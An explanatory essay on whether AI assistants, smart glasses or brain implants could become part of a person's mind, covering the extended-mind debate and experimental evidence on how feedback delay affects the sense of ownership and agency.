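# Can an AI system become part of a human mind? Delay, bandwidth and integration

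## What would it mean for a machine to be part of a mind?

Extended cognition is the view that things outside a person's body can be parts of that person's thinking, not only aids to it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for it in *The extended mind* (1998), where their main examples were a video game and a notebook. AI systems are a newer candidate. People consult AI assistants through a screen or by voice, and engineers are working on devices that connect computers to the brain. Whether an AI system could become a working part of someone's thinking, and how fast and closely connected it would have to be, are partly philosophical questions and partly matters that experimenters can measure.

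Most AI assistants run on a language model, a large neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction, each time adding the new fragment to the text it works from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the model's memory to a person's: the text it can take in at one time serves as working memory, the knowledge fixed in the network by training serves as long-term memory, and any separate store that developers attach is much like a notebook.

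Suppose Ruth is at a conference and meets a man she worked with years ago, but can't remember his name. She might wait for it to come back to her, or turn aside and search the contacts on her phone. She might be wearing an AI earpiece, linked to a small camera, that matches his face to a record and speaks the name into her ear. Or she might have an implant that sends the name straight to her brain, so that it comes to her much as names usually do.

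The implant is imaginary, but most of the earpiece exists. *AR Secretary Agent* (2025) describes glasses that combine face recognition with a language model's summaries of the wearer's earlier conversations. *REMORA* (2026) presents a voice assistant for people with failing memories that extracts names, appointments and the locations of objects from recorded speech. Glasses with no display went on pre-order in November 2026. Rojas (2026) explains in *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses* that Google's Gemini model processes what the wearer sees and hears and responds only through the speakers. Identifying people by their faces is the sensitive part. Horne (2026) described in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* unreleased code in Meta's app that seemed meant to identify people in view of its glasses. Meta removed the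 code that same month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

Latency and bandwidth describe the link between Ruth and any of these devices. Latency is the delay between a request, intention or event and the response to it, which here means the time between Ruth wanting the name and having it. Bandwidth is the amount of information the link can carry per second, usually measured in bits per second, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. The two vary independently. A hard disk sent by post has a huge bandwidth but a latency of days, while a doorbell has almost no bandwidth and hardly any delay. Ruth's problem is nearly all latency. Picking one name out of a thousand acquaintances takes about ten bits, which any link can carry, but she needs them before the pause becomes embarrassing.

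A third term, cognitive module, comes from a passing remark in the 1998 paper. Clark and Chalmers imagined that people might one day plug modules into their brains, such as one for extra short-term memory. They held that the processes involving such a module would be as cognitive as if they had always been there. A module in this loose sense is any component that does a definable part of a person's thinking, such as remembering or calculating. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word more strictly, for mental systems that run automatically and largely in isolation from the person's other knowledge. An AI assistant could be a module in the loose sense without resembling one of Fodor's.

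### Through the senses or through the skull

Ruth's phone and earpiece reach her through her eyes, ears and fingers, while the implant bypasses them. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, treats this difference as important and illustrates the direct connection with an example from Clark. Diva suffers minor brain damage and can no longer do simple division. Surgeons connect her brain to an external silicon circuit, by wires or radio, and she divides as well as before, with the circuit doing a small part of the work. This is an extended circuit, an outside device connected directly to brain processes.

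Chalmers points out that even the most persistent opponents of the extended mind grant that Diva's circuit would take part in her thinking. So he came to regard the original statement of the thesis as too weak, since it counted such opponents as supporters. His revised version holds that outside things can partly constitute a person's mental states and processes because of the person's sensorimotor interaction with them, which means seeing, hearing and acting. Sensorimotor extension is the disputed kind, and the only kind a chatbot on a phone could offer.

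Real devices may mix the routes. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. A paralysed man might use one to spell out a question to a language model through electrodes, then read the reply on a monitor. A brain implant alone therefore does not put someone in Diva's position, because her circuit takes its input from her brain and returns its output there without her having to read or listen to anything.

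### Tetris, Otto and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers began with Tetris, the computer game in which the player must fit falling shapes into gaps. They compared three players. The first rotates each shape in her imagination to see whether it fits. The second can press a button to rotate the shape on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a neural implant that can rotate the shape as fast as the computer does; she chooses between the implant and her imagination.

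Turning a shape with the button is faster than turning it mentally. Clark and Chalmers took their figures from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that a 90-degree turn takes about 100 milliseconds on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button, compared with about 1,000 mentally. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button before they know where a shape will go, to find out whether it fits. They called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier, whereas a pragmatic action, such as putting cement in a hole, is done for the physical change itself.

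The argument is that the implant's rotation looks as cognitive as rotation in the imagination, and the button's rotation has the same computational structure as the implant's, only spread across a person and a machine. Someone who accepts the implant's rotation as cognitive but rejects the button's therefore needs a reason other than the machine's location outside the skull, because whether the skull matters is the question in dispute. Under the underlying rule, which Clark later called the parity principle, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. Critics have several replies, chiefly that being connected to a thinking system does not make something part of it.

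The Tetris example concerns a process that lasts a fraction of a second. To argue that beliefs can also extend beyond the head, Clark and Chalmers imagined two people, Inga and Otto, who each hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she searched her memory, since people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as the stored memory does for her.

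A natural objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and came to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He and Chalmers answered that one could describe Inga the same way, as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing, and they thought the same was true for Otto.

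Clark and Chalmers also argued that a low-bandwidth connection does not disqualify a memory. The link between Inga's memory and the rest of her mind probably has much higher bandwidth than the link between Otto and his notebook. To show that this difference doesn't settle the matter, they imagined Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose biological memory has only a low-grade link to her central systems. Lucy may think less efficiently, but they held that she believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the address. They would hesitate to say she believed it if she had to struggle hard for the address and often failed, or if she needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it.

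### Conditions without a number

Not everything a person can look up is part of their mind, but Clark and Chalmers named four features that made Otto's notebook a clear case of something that is.

- It is constantly present in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
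- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They had doubts about the last, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs without ever endorsing them. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark kept only three conditions, which he called "rough-and-ready": the resource is reliably available and typically used, the person more or less automatically trusts it, and the information is easily accessible when required. The cyberpunk implant met these conditions, but a book in his home library did not, and neither did mobile access to Google, because people don't automatically trust it.

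Devices can meet these conditions to different degrees, and some fall short by design. The AI assistant in *The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) is designed to sit behind the ear for a short session of work and then go back in a pocket, because a device that is always on can make people uneasy. That may be considerate, but it sacrifices constancy. Trust is a harder condition for language models to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats it as the condition that a model fails when used well, because its output needs checking. The assistant in *REMORA* gives no answer when it has no record to support one, because users in Otto's position would act on an invented memory as if it were fact.

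The requirement of easy access already limits latency. If Otto had needed half a day to find a page, nobody would say that he knew the address all along. But Clark and Chalmers did not specify a maximum delay, and neither did Clark when he restated the condition. The Tetris timings do not provide one either, because they show only that one way of rotating a shape is faster than another.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, have tried to turn the condition into a calculation. They wrote mainly about AI agents, programs that work through a task in repeated steps, but they ran a human through the same formula. Let *r* be the time that one step of reasoning takes, *c* the time that one lookup takes, and β the largest share of total time that lookups may use up. The number of lookups a thinker can afford per step is then

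*f* = β/(1 − β) × *r*/*c*.

Suppose a person's deliberate steps last about a second and they can spare a tenth of their time for lookups. If a lookup takes 100 milliseconds, *f* is about 1.1, so the person can consult the store at every step. If it takes three seconds, as opening a notebook might, *f* falls to about 0.04, or one lookup every 27 steps. Working memory holds what someone is thinking about, and Khan and Lipizzi conclude that Otto's notebook is too slow for that role but can still be long-term memory. This is consistent with Clark and Chalmers's argument, which treats the notebook only as a store of standing beliefs.

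The one-tenth figure is a stipulation, and the human timings are rough values that Khan and Lipizzi did not measure, so 100 milliseconds is not a finding about minds. The ratio is useful because it ties the speed a device needs to the pace of the thinking it serves. If Ruth's phone takes fifteen seconds to produce a name, that is fast enough when she is addressing an envelope but far too slow when she is shaking someone's hand.

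### Four claims that people run together

When someone says that AI is becoming part of the human mind, they may mean any of four things.

The most modest claim is that a person and a machine perform better together than the person does alone. This often involves cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a calculator, satellite navigation or the internet, to reduce the mental work of a task (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). A stronger claim is that the machine is part of the person's cognition. The philosopher Michael Wheeler illustrates the difference with someone who solves a jigsaw puzzle by moving the pieces about. If the pieces only improve the solver's performance, the thinking still happens in the solver. In extended cognition, the pieces are part of the physical material of the thinking, in the same sense as the active neurons are.

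A further claim is that the machine's output feels like the person's own thought. Psychologists distinguish the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing an action or its effect, from the sense of ownership, the feeling that a body part, a tool or a thought is one's own. The most ambitious claim is that the machine is part of what makes the person conscious. Clark and Chalmers did not make this claim, and they allowed that experiences may depend on the brain alone even if beliefs do not. In *Spreading the Joy*, Clark later reviewed the arguments for extending consciousness beyond the head and found them flawed.

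Ruth's four ways of getting a name show how much these can differ. If she checks her phone once, she can greet the man correctly when she would otherwise have failed. This improves her performance, but the phone is no more part of her memory than a guidebook is part of a tourist's. If she wears the earpiece every day for years and trusts it without thinking, the names stored in it may well count among her beliefs on Clark and Chalmers's account, even though hearing a voice in her ear feels nothing like remembering. They saw no problem with that, because they did not think that how it feels to retrieve something settles whether it is a belief. Otto, after all, has to look at a page.

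Making the earpiece part of Ruth's cognition does not guarantee that she will perform better either. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he believes it is there and walks there. If Ruth's trusted earpiece stores the wrong name for her old colleague, she has a false belief about his name and will greet him by the wrong one, which is worse than using no name.

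A thought can also feel like one's own when no device is part of the person's mind. If somebody behind Ruth says "Martin" and she does not notice hearing it, the name may come to her a moment later as if she had remembered it unaided. The implant might produce the same feeling every time, or it might equally produce names that seem to come from nowhere. The wiring alone does not determine which of these happens.

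Consciousness is a separate question, because a device can cause an experience without being part of its physical basis. The earpiece causes Ruth to hear a name, as a doorbell causes her to hear a ring. An implant that only stored names and released them on demand could also cause her experiences without being part of their basis, however smoothly it worked. Chalmers holds that conscious information has to be directly available, meaning that it can guide reasoning and action without first being perceived. Anything Ruth reads or hears fails that condition. An extended circuit could meet it, and Chalmers accepts that if such a circuit took over the brain processes on which consciousness depends, part of the physical basis of her experience would lie outside her head.

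## Is being connected to a brain enough to be part of a mind?

Most critics of Clark and Chalmers accept that notebooks, phones and computers help people think, but deny that this makes the tools part of the thinking. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense. In it, Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and he answers that it was coupled to the mathematician.

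One serious objection, the coupling-constitution objection, is that a causal connection to a system, however close, does not make something part of that system. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, Otto could always have his notebook at hand, use it often and trust it completely without it being part of his memory. Adams and Aizawa add that someone could treat a rock the same way, though a rock holds no information to trust.

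Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that nobody supposed the pencil itself was thinking. A single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, yet it belongs to a system that does. Clark uses coupling to explain how an object comes to belong to such a system, and he agrees that only some kinds of coupling are enough. The coupling has to put information where it can guide behaviour easily, reliably and automatically, as memory usually does. Chalmers adds that he and Clark never argued that an object is part of a mind just because it is connected to one. They relied on the parity principle, which compares what a process outside the head does with what one inside the head would do.

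These replies deal with the joke, but they leave open what sort of thing can become a component. Adams and Aizawa think it depends on the nature of the process. They want a "mark of the cognitive", a general account of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no established one.

### What would a thinking part have to be like?

They propose that cognition consists of particular kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content. Content is what a word, picture or thought is about. The word "dog" is about dogs only because English speakers use it that way, so its content is derived. On their view, a thought about a dog doesn't depend on any such convention, so its content is non-derived. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but it can't agree that a certain group of nerve cells will mean this, because nobody knows how to pick out the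 right cells.

This requirement counts against Otto's notebook, which contains only English writing, and equally against the words of a chatbot's answer. It is harder to say whether anything inside the language model has content of its own, because Adams and Aizawa have no settled theory of where such content comes from.

Clark objected that people can solve problems by picturing Venn diagrams, whose overlapping circles get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa answered that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, but a mental image of those circles gets its content in some other way. Nobody could picture a car before someone invented cars, but a mental image of a car still doesn't get its content from convention.

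Clark's better example is a Martian who stores images of written text in its head and reads them later. Most people would count this store as part of the Martian's memory, even before the Martian reads anything from it. If so, Otto's notebook can't be excluded from his memory just because it contains conventional writing. Clark also denies that each part of a thinking system needs every feature that the whole needs. Perhaps a mind must be capable of consciousness, but that doesn't mean each of its parts must be. In *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, Kaplan (2012) considers non-derived content too poorly defined to settle the dispute.

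The other half of the proposal concerns how brains process information. Adams and Aizawa argued that brains work on different principles from DVD players, digital cameras and other electronics, and that this explains why brains can handle language and recognise faces when the devices cannot. This evidence is now out of date, since language models handle language and camera glasses can recognise faces. Adams and Aizawa could still say that the machines get these results by different means, but they would then have to explain which differences stop a process from being cognitive, and why.

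### Embedded in the world but not extended into it

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers the critics an alternative called embedded cognition. It holds that thinking takes place inside the person but depends heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on things outside the body. He imagines a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man can turn towards whatever shows signs of life instead of comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of his friend. On this view, the room reduces the mental work he has to do but is not part of his mind.

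Rupert argues that even if we can't understand someone's thinking without studying their surroundings, that doesn't make the surroundings part of the thinking. A historian who wants to understand Germany's invasion of Poland has to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Rupert thinks that if the two views explain people's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the embedded view because it requires less change to existing ideas about the mind. He also argues that the extended view explains behaviour less well. If someone tried to follow a conversation by writing everything down and flipping back through a notebook, the conversation would break down. A psychologist has to explain why ordinary memory can do this job and a notebook can't, and treating them as two examples of the same thing hides the difference.

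Defenders answer that parity never required Otto's notebook and Inga's memory to match in fine detail. Farkas sets out a possible version of this answer in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, many of her related beliefs change too, whereas Otto has to delete the old address and then check his other entries. But people also fail to connect their beliefs, as when they expect to be at the dentist and at a lecture on the same afternoon, and a smart electronic organiser can update related entries by itself. Kaplan sees no neutral way to decide how detailed the comparison should be, and this part of the argument seems to have stalled there.

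Better devices could remove some of the differences Rupert describes. The notebook in his example fails in conversation largely because it is slow and clumsy, and an earpiece that supplied what was needed in time would not have that problem. His preference for the more conservative theory would still apply, because even a very fast device may be only a tool.

### Would people believe everything on the internet?

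Another worry is that Clark and Chalmers's conditions let in too much. Critics call this cognitive bloat. Gillett and colleagues (2022) describe it as the danger that, without skin and skull as a boundary, cognitive systems will expand to include everything that affects them. Rupert's example is a telephone service that gives out listed numbers. Otto can always ring it, he acts on what the operator tells him, and he believes it automatically. Under the conditions, he therefore already believes the correct number of everyone in the directory, even people he has never heard of. Rupert finds this absurd.

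The past-endorsement condition would keep these numbers out, but Rupert thinks it would seriously weaken Clark and Chalmers's position. If an outside record counts only because consciousness inside the head once approved it, then what is inside the head has a special status after all, and it seems more natural to say that Otto's mind uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of it. Chalmers would reduce the bloat by requiring the person to endorse the information when retrieving it, and perhaps to have endorsed it in the past too. He would accept any surprising beliefs that remained.

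Farkas describes a case that resembles using a modern chatbot. Lotte is a philosophy student who passes her exams by writing down what a consultant, available day or night, tells her over a radio link. She understands the answers and trusts them completely. When her professor objects, she says that she had no help from anyone else, because the consultant's knowledge was part of her own mind. Farkas thinks that anyone who accepts that Otto has his belief about the museum will be under considerable pressure to accept that Lotte has her knowledge of philosophy.

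Requiring past endorsement would at least separate two uses of AI. A chatbot can answer a question its user has never considered, so the user can't have endorsed the answer beforehand. An assistant that stores the user's own decisions and appointments is much more like Otto's notebook. Without this requirement, someone who automatically trusted a chatbot might already hold thousands of beliefs about subjects they have never thought about. The requirement applies to beliefs, however, so it doesn't settle when an outside device can take part in a process such as division.

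### Why the critics accept Diva

In a 2009 letter to the London Review of Books, *Where is my mind?*, Clark introduced Diva, whose circuit takes part in division. He was replying to Jerry Fodor's review of *Supersizing the Mind*. Fodor had asked whether a phone or notebook could literally be part of someone's mind, and whether minds have parts at all.

Clark began with a real spiny lobster. Researchers damaged one of its nerve cells and replaced it with a silicon circuit, which restored the lobster's control of its rhythmic chewing. Diva has the same kind of repair, except that her circuit restores a mental ability, division. Clark then changed her connection in stages. If a wired circuit can do part of her division, a portable device that communicates wirelessly with her brain should be able to as well. If the device then sends its signals through her eyes or ears, she has the kind of extended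 mind that he and Chalmers described.

According to Chalmers, the opponents who accept Diva's circuit are Adams, Aizawa and Rupert. They resist only the step from the circuit to her senses, which fits what they say elsewhere. Adams and Aizawa think that cognition currently happens only in the brain but could extend beyond it. Rupert assumes that extended cognition is possible and asks whether it helps explain actual people. All three object that notebooks work differently from memory, but Clark stipulates that the circuit restores what Diva's damaged brain used to do.

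Farkas explains why the claim about Diva is easy to accept. The circuit replaces something that was already part of the physical basis of her calculating, so there is good reason to count the circuit as part of that basis too. Even Descartes, who thought the mind was immaterial, could have agreed, because he regarded the body as a machine, and a machine can take a spare part of a slightly different shape.

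Otto's notebook raises a different problem, because he has to look up what Inga recalls. Farkas imagines that Otto consults an immaterial demon instead, to show that the notebook's location is not what matters. People who deny that the notebook gives him a belief will probably say the same about the demon, even though it takes up no space outside his head. For Farkas, the controversial claim is that something can count as a belief even when it reaches consciousness in this unusual way.

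Chalmers considered several ways to strengthen the thesis so that it would exclude Diva. One option was to claim that minds actually are extended, not just that they could be. But then the truth of a philosophical thesis would depend on when it was stated. His colleague Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote it in 1995 and has since become true because of smartphones. Farkas's version concerned standing states such as beliefs, so it left out the rotation of shapes in Tetris.

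Chalmers settled on the sensorimotor version because the disputed cases all involve perception and action. Otto reads and writes in his notebook, and the Tetris player watches the screen and presses a button, but Diva uses her circuit without perceiving it or acting on it. Chalmers preferred the word "sensorimotor" because a person rearranging tiles on a rack uses eyes and hands even if, as he and Clark once suggested, the rearranging is part of thought and not really action. He now considers that suggestion a stretch.

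### Perception and action as the edge of the mind

Stating the thesis this way also makes clear the objection that Chalmers considers by far the strongest, which is that the mind may consist of whatever happens between perception and action. Otto's notebook would then lie outside his mind because he has to look at it, and Diva's circuit would lie inside hers because her brain exchanges signals with it directly. This is a better boundary than the skull because it gives a reason for treating the two cases differently.

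Chalmers replies by rejecting the boundary, even though this means revising some ordinary ideas about the mind. He argues that the important explanatory role of mental states need not depend on the line between perception and action. Inga walks to 53rd Street because of what she remembers, and Otto because of what his notebook contains. The two explanations have much the same form, although Otto has to read the address. Chalmers does not think the objection is decisive, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. His reply works best for something like an address, which Otto can look up before he sets off. It is less convincing for Rupert's conversation, where having to read and write changes what the person can do.

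*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* accepts that perception and action bound the mind, but uses a Markov blanket to locate that boundary. A Markov blanket is the set of variables in a network of causes through which the inside and the outside affect each other. Such boundaries can sit inside larger ones, some of which may include objects in a person's surroundings. A critic could still ask why the mind should extend to one of those larger boundaries when there is a smaller one around the person.

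### Implants, chatbots and typing with the brain

An implant that does a brain circuit's job is therefore the easy case for extended cognition, but an AI system connected to a brain need not do such a job. Clark allowed that Diva's device could provide a new ability, but Farkas accepted the circuit because it replaced an existing part. An implant that delivered a language model's opinions straight to someone's brain might be more like an adviser the person couldn't ignore. The direct connection would avoid the objection about perception and action, but Adams and Aizawa could still ask what makes the implant part of the person's thinking.

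A brain-computer interface (BCI) that only types prompts is harder to classify. Chalmers puts BCIs closer to extended circuits than to notebooks, insofar as they bypass perception and operate below the level of the person's actions. But a paralysed man who spells out a question through electrodes is deliberately writing a message, and he reads the answer with his eyes. The electrodes may be part of how he acts, as a prosthetic hand might be, but the language model receives a finished question and returns text, as it would for someone at a keyboard. So, as with a chatbot, it is disputed whether the model is part of his mind.

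Some devices are hard to classify even though they need no implant. Clark's letter describes trials at the MIT Media Lab of "memory glasses" that match a face to stored information and give the wearer a cue, such as a name. The cue helped wearers even when it flashed too briefly for them to notice it consciously. Clark thought this made the use of the eyes an "unimportant channel detail". Chalmers would still count such cases as sensorimotor extension, but he admits that unconscious perception is a step towards how an extended circuit works.

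### Can an experiment decide?

Kaplan has proposed the mutual manipulability test, which doesn't require first agreeing on what cognition is. The test comes from philosophers of science who study how biologists identify the parts of a mechanism. Under it, something is a component if changing it changes the whole activity, and changing the whole activity changes it.

In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Krickel illustrates the criterion with a mouse that has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. If the hippocampus, a brain region that maps space, is a component of the mouse's navigation, disturbing it should change how the mouse navigates, and changing how the mouse navigates should change what the hippocampus does.

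Kaplan applied the test to an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks, repeatedly glancing back at it instead of memorising the whole pattern. Giving them the task changed their eye movements, and they took much longer to finish when they had to keep their gaze fixed on one spot. Kaplan concluded that the eye movements were components of the memory process. Gravity fails the test because changing the copying has no effect on gravity, even though changing gravity might affect the copying.

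*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes testing whether people and the language models they use affect each other. Researchers would alter a model's memory, context or training and see whether the person reasoned differently. They would also alter the person's goals or prompts and see what changed in the model. The paper reports no results, but the effects would probably run both ways, since a model's answers influence how people reason and their prompts influence its answers. Two people who exchange letters affect each other in the same way, so the plan also requires a high degree of integration, which it would measure along eight dimensions.

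Krickel gives a simpler example of why two-way influence is not enough. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. So the test must also require that a component lie within the larger activity in space and time. Some philosophers object that this requirement assumes what is in dispute. Krickel disagrees, because lying within an activity is only a necessary condition. A mouse's digestion lies within its swimming in this sense, but nobody thinks digestion is a component of navigation.

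The experiments are also hard to interpret. Ideally, a researcher changes one thing and sees what happens to another. But a researcher can't change a whole activity without directly changing some of its parts, so a change in a part may not be an effect of the change in the whole. To solve this, Krickel divides the activity into stages. Changing the block pattern at an early stage should alter the eye movements that follow, and altering the eye movements should change the copying after that.

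Even then, the test is too permissive. If a researcher holds someone's arms still, the copying changes, and if the researcher changes the pattern, the arms move differently. Arm movements therefore pass, and so would the movements of Otto's legs as he finds his way to the museum. Kaplan regards the arms as background, and nobody would take them as evidence that memory extends beyond the brain. The test identifies what contributes to a behaviour, but doesn't separate the thinking behind it from the movements that carry it out. Krickel proposes also requiring a cognitive component to be "behaviour unspecific", which roughly means that it isn't tied to one particular behaviour.

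*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends the test by questioning the sharp division between causes and components that Adams and Aizawa rely on. It argues that when two things influence each other continuously, a cause can also be a component. On this view, a device that responds while its user is still thinking would be a better candidate for part of a mind than a chatbot that waits for a finished prompt. But two people dancing together also influence each other continuously, and they don't obviously share a mind.

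## How much delay stops a device from feeling like one's own?

A device can feel like one's own whether or not it is part of one's mind, so psychologists can study the feeling without settling the philosophical argument. They have mostly studied it with false or simulated hands. An experimenter makes the hand respond late and asks participants whether it feels like theirs (ownership) and whether they feel they are moving it (agency).

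### The rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, a person sits with one hand hidden and a rubber hand in view. An experimenter strokes both with paintbrushes at the same time, and many people soon feel that the rubber hand is their own. The illusion weakens or fails if the strokes are out of sync. For years, most experimenters compared synchronized strokes only with strokes half a second or more apart, so nobody knew how much delay was enough to disrupt the illusion.

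*Rubber Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback* (Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki, 2009) reports an experiment in which eighteen men watched a rubber hand on a screen while two brushes, fixed together, stroked it and their own hidden hand. A device delayed the picture by about 100 to 600 milliseconds (ms), in steps of 100, and each man spent three minutes at each delay. The men rated a list of statements from −3 to +3. For the statement whose ratings changed with delay, the average was 2.06 at 100 ms and fell as the delay grew. It was reliably above zero at 500 ms but not at 600, and the ratings up to 300 ms were reliably higher than the rating at 600.

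The idea that ownership needs a delay under 300 ms often comes from this experiment, which supports it less strongly than it seems to. Ratings of only one of the nine statements changed with delay. In the standard questionnaire, that statement is about the touch seeming to come from the brush on the rubber hand. Ratings of the statement that the rubber hand felt like one's own did not change reliably.

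Shibuya, Unenaka and Ohki (2021), in *Predictability of Delayed Visual Feedback Under Rubber Hand Illusion Modulates Localization*, found a clearer effect in 28 people. Ownership ratings were highest at a delay of 80 ms and intermediate at 280 ms. At 480 and 680 ms, people denied that the hand felt like theirs. Even at 80 ms, only half agreed that it felt like theirs, so a limit on delay applies only to people who feel the illusion.

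More recent experiments use robots to tap the hands, which allows finer timing. In *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration*, D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (2026) asked people after each series of taps whether the rubber hand felt like their own. They fitted a bell curve to the "yes" answers at different delays and took its standard deviation as the width of the window. In 30 people, the window was about 165 ms wide for ownership and 125 ms for judging whether the taps were simultaneous.

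These figures are standard deviations, not cut-offs, so they are less strict than they look next to 300 ms. A bell curve is still at 61% of its full height one standard deviation from its centre, and at about 14% two standard deviations away. With a window of 165 ms, "yes" answers therefore become rare at around 330 ms, which fits the older results well.

The window also differs between people, and was narrower in those with a faster alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly ten cycles a second. When D'Angelo and colleagues applied a weak alternating current to the scalp to slow this rhythm, the ownership window widened to about 208 ms, and a faster-alternating current narrowed it to about 138 ms.

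Even much smaller mismatches have some effect. *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception* (Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 people with two rubber hands at once. A robot tapped one in time with the person's real hand and the other 18 to 150 ms out of time. Asked which rubber hand felt more like theirs, people chose the synchronised one more often than chance once the mismatch reached 31 ms, but not at 18 ms. When the rubber hands were turned to an impossible angle, the choices fell to chance, so people were not just picking the hand with the better timing. Ownership seems to fade gradually, starting at about 30 ms and ending somewhere between 300 and 600 ms.

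### Moving a hand that responds late

Unlike a rubber hand, most devices respond to what their users do. In *‘Robot’ Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, Ismail and Shimada (2016) had 16 students wear a glove that recorded their movements and drove a virtual hand, which appeared roughly where their own hand was. The virtual hand lagged behind the real one by 90 to 590 ms. Up to 190 ms, the students felt both that the hand was theirs and that they were moving it. From 290 to 490 ms, they still felt that they were moving it, though more weakly, but it no longer felt like their hand. At 590 ms, they felt neither.

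People can also notice delays much shorter than those that stop them feeling responsible for what happens. Osumi, Nobusako and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship and difference between delay detection ability and judgment*, tested 58 people on two tasks. In one, they moved a finger while watching it on a delayed video and said whether the video was in time with the movement. On average, they were equally likely to say yes or no at a delay of 184 ms. In the other, they pressed a button that made a square on a screen jump after a delay, and said whether they had caused the jump. On average, they were equally likely to say yes or no at a delay of 566 ms.

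The two limits were only weakly related. How well people noticed delay explained about 8% of the variation in how much delay they could tolerate and still feel a sense of agency. But the tasks differed in more than the question participants were asked, since one involved their own finger and the other a white square. People know that buttons make things happen on screens, which may preserve their sense of agency even when the timing feels wrong.

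People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, people said "it was me" less often as the delay rose from 100 to 600 ms, and the drop was steeper when the delay affected the result of an action than when it affected the movement of a virtual hand. But *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* describes an experiment in which people had to attribute a delayed movement either to themselves or to an outside cause, and they still chose themselves at delays of up to 1,100 ms.

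People can feel in control of a delayed device if it helps them succeed. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked people to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. When the computer ignored wrong key presses, people felt more in control, even though the dot responded to fewer of their commands. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2017) found that people noticed the delay less when they had this kind of help, and that those who noticed it less felt more agency. Wen's 2019 review covers many experiments in which late feedback weakens the sense of control. The dot experiments suggest that a rather slow AI system's actions may still feel like the user's own if the system does what the user wants.

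### Noticing a delay, being hampered by it and losing the feeling

An obvious delay can be harmless, and even a harmful one doesn't always make a device feel foreign. When someone drags an object across a touchscreen, any delay appears as a gap between finger and object. *How Much Faster is Fast Enough?* (Deber et al., 2015) found that people could detect a delay of about 11 ms when dragging. When tapping, which leaves no such gap, they could detect a delay only once it reached about 69 ms.

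Delayed feedback can disrupt a skill such as speech. In *Selective Vocal Effects of Delayed Auditory Feedback*, Fairbanks (1955) had people read aloud while they heard their own voices late through headphones. The disruption was greatest at a delay of about 200 ms and smaller at longer delays. Readers can stumble badly in this situation without doubting that the voice is their own.

Some delay is useful in a prosthetic hand controlled by signals from the wearer's muscles, because the controller reads the signals more accurately when it has longer to collect them. Farrell and Weir (2007), in *The Optimal Controller Delay for Myoelectric Prostheses*, had 20 able-bodied people move blocks with a prosthetic hand at delays from almost zero to 300 ms. Performance worsened steadily as the delay grew. They recommended about 100 ms for a fast hand and 125 ms for a slower one, as a compromise between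 responsiveness and accuracy. They did not measure whether the hand felt like part of the body.

The table puts these results together, with agency listed separately from ownership.

| What the delay does | Situation | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice it | Dragging an object on a touchscreen | About 11 ms | Deber and colleagues |
| People notice it | Watching one's own finger on video | About 184 ms | Osumi and colleagues |
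| It harms performance | Moving blocks with a prosthetic hand | Steady decline; 100–125 ms recommended | Farrell and Weir |
| It harms performance | Reading aloud while hearing one's voice late | Worst at about 200 ms | Fairbanks |
| It ends ownership | Moving a virtual hand | Between 190 and 290 ms | Ismail and Shimada |
| It ends ownership | Watching a rubber hand while feeling the strokes | Between about 300 and 600 ms | Shimada and colleagues; Shibuya and colleagues |
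| It ends agency | Moving a virtual hand | Between 490 and 590 ms | Ismail and Shimada |
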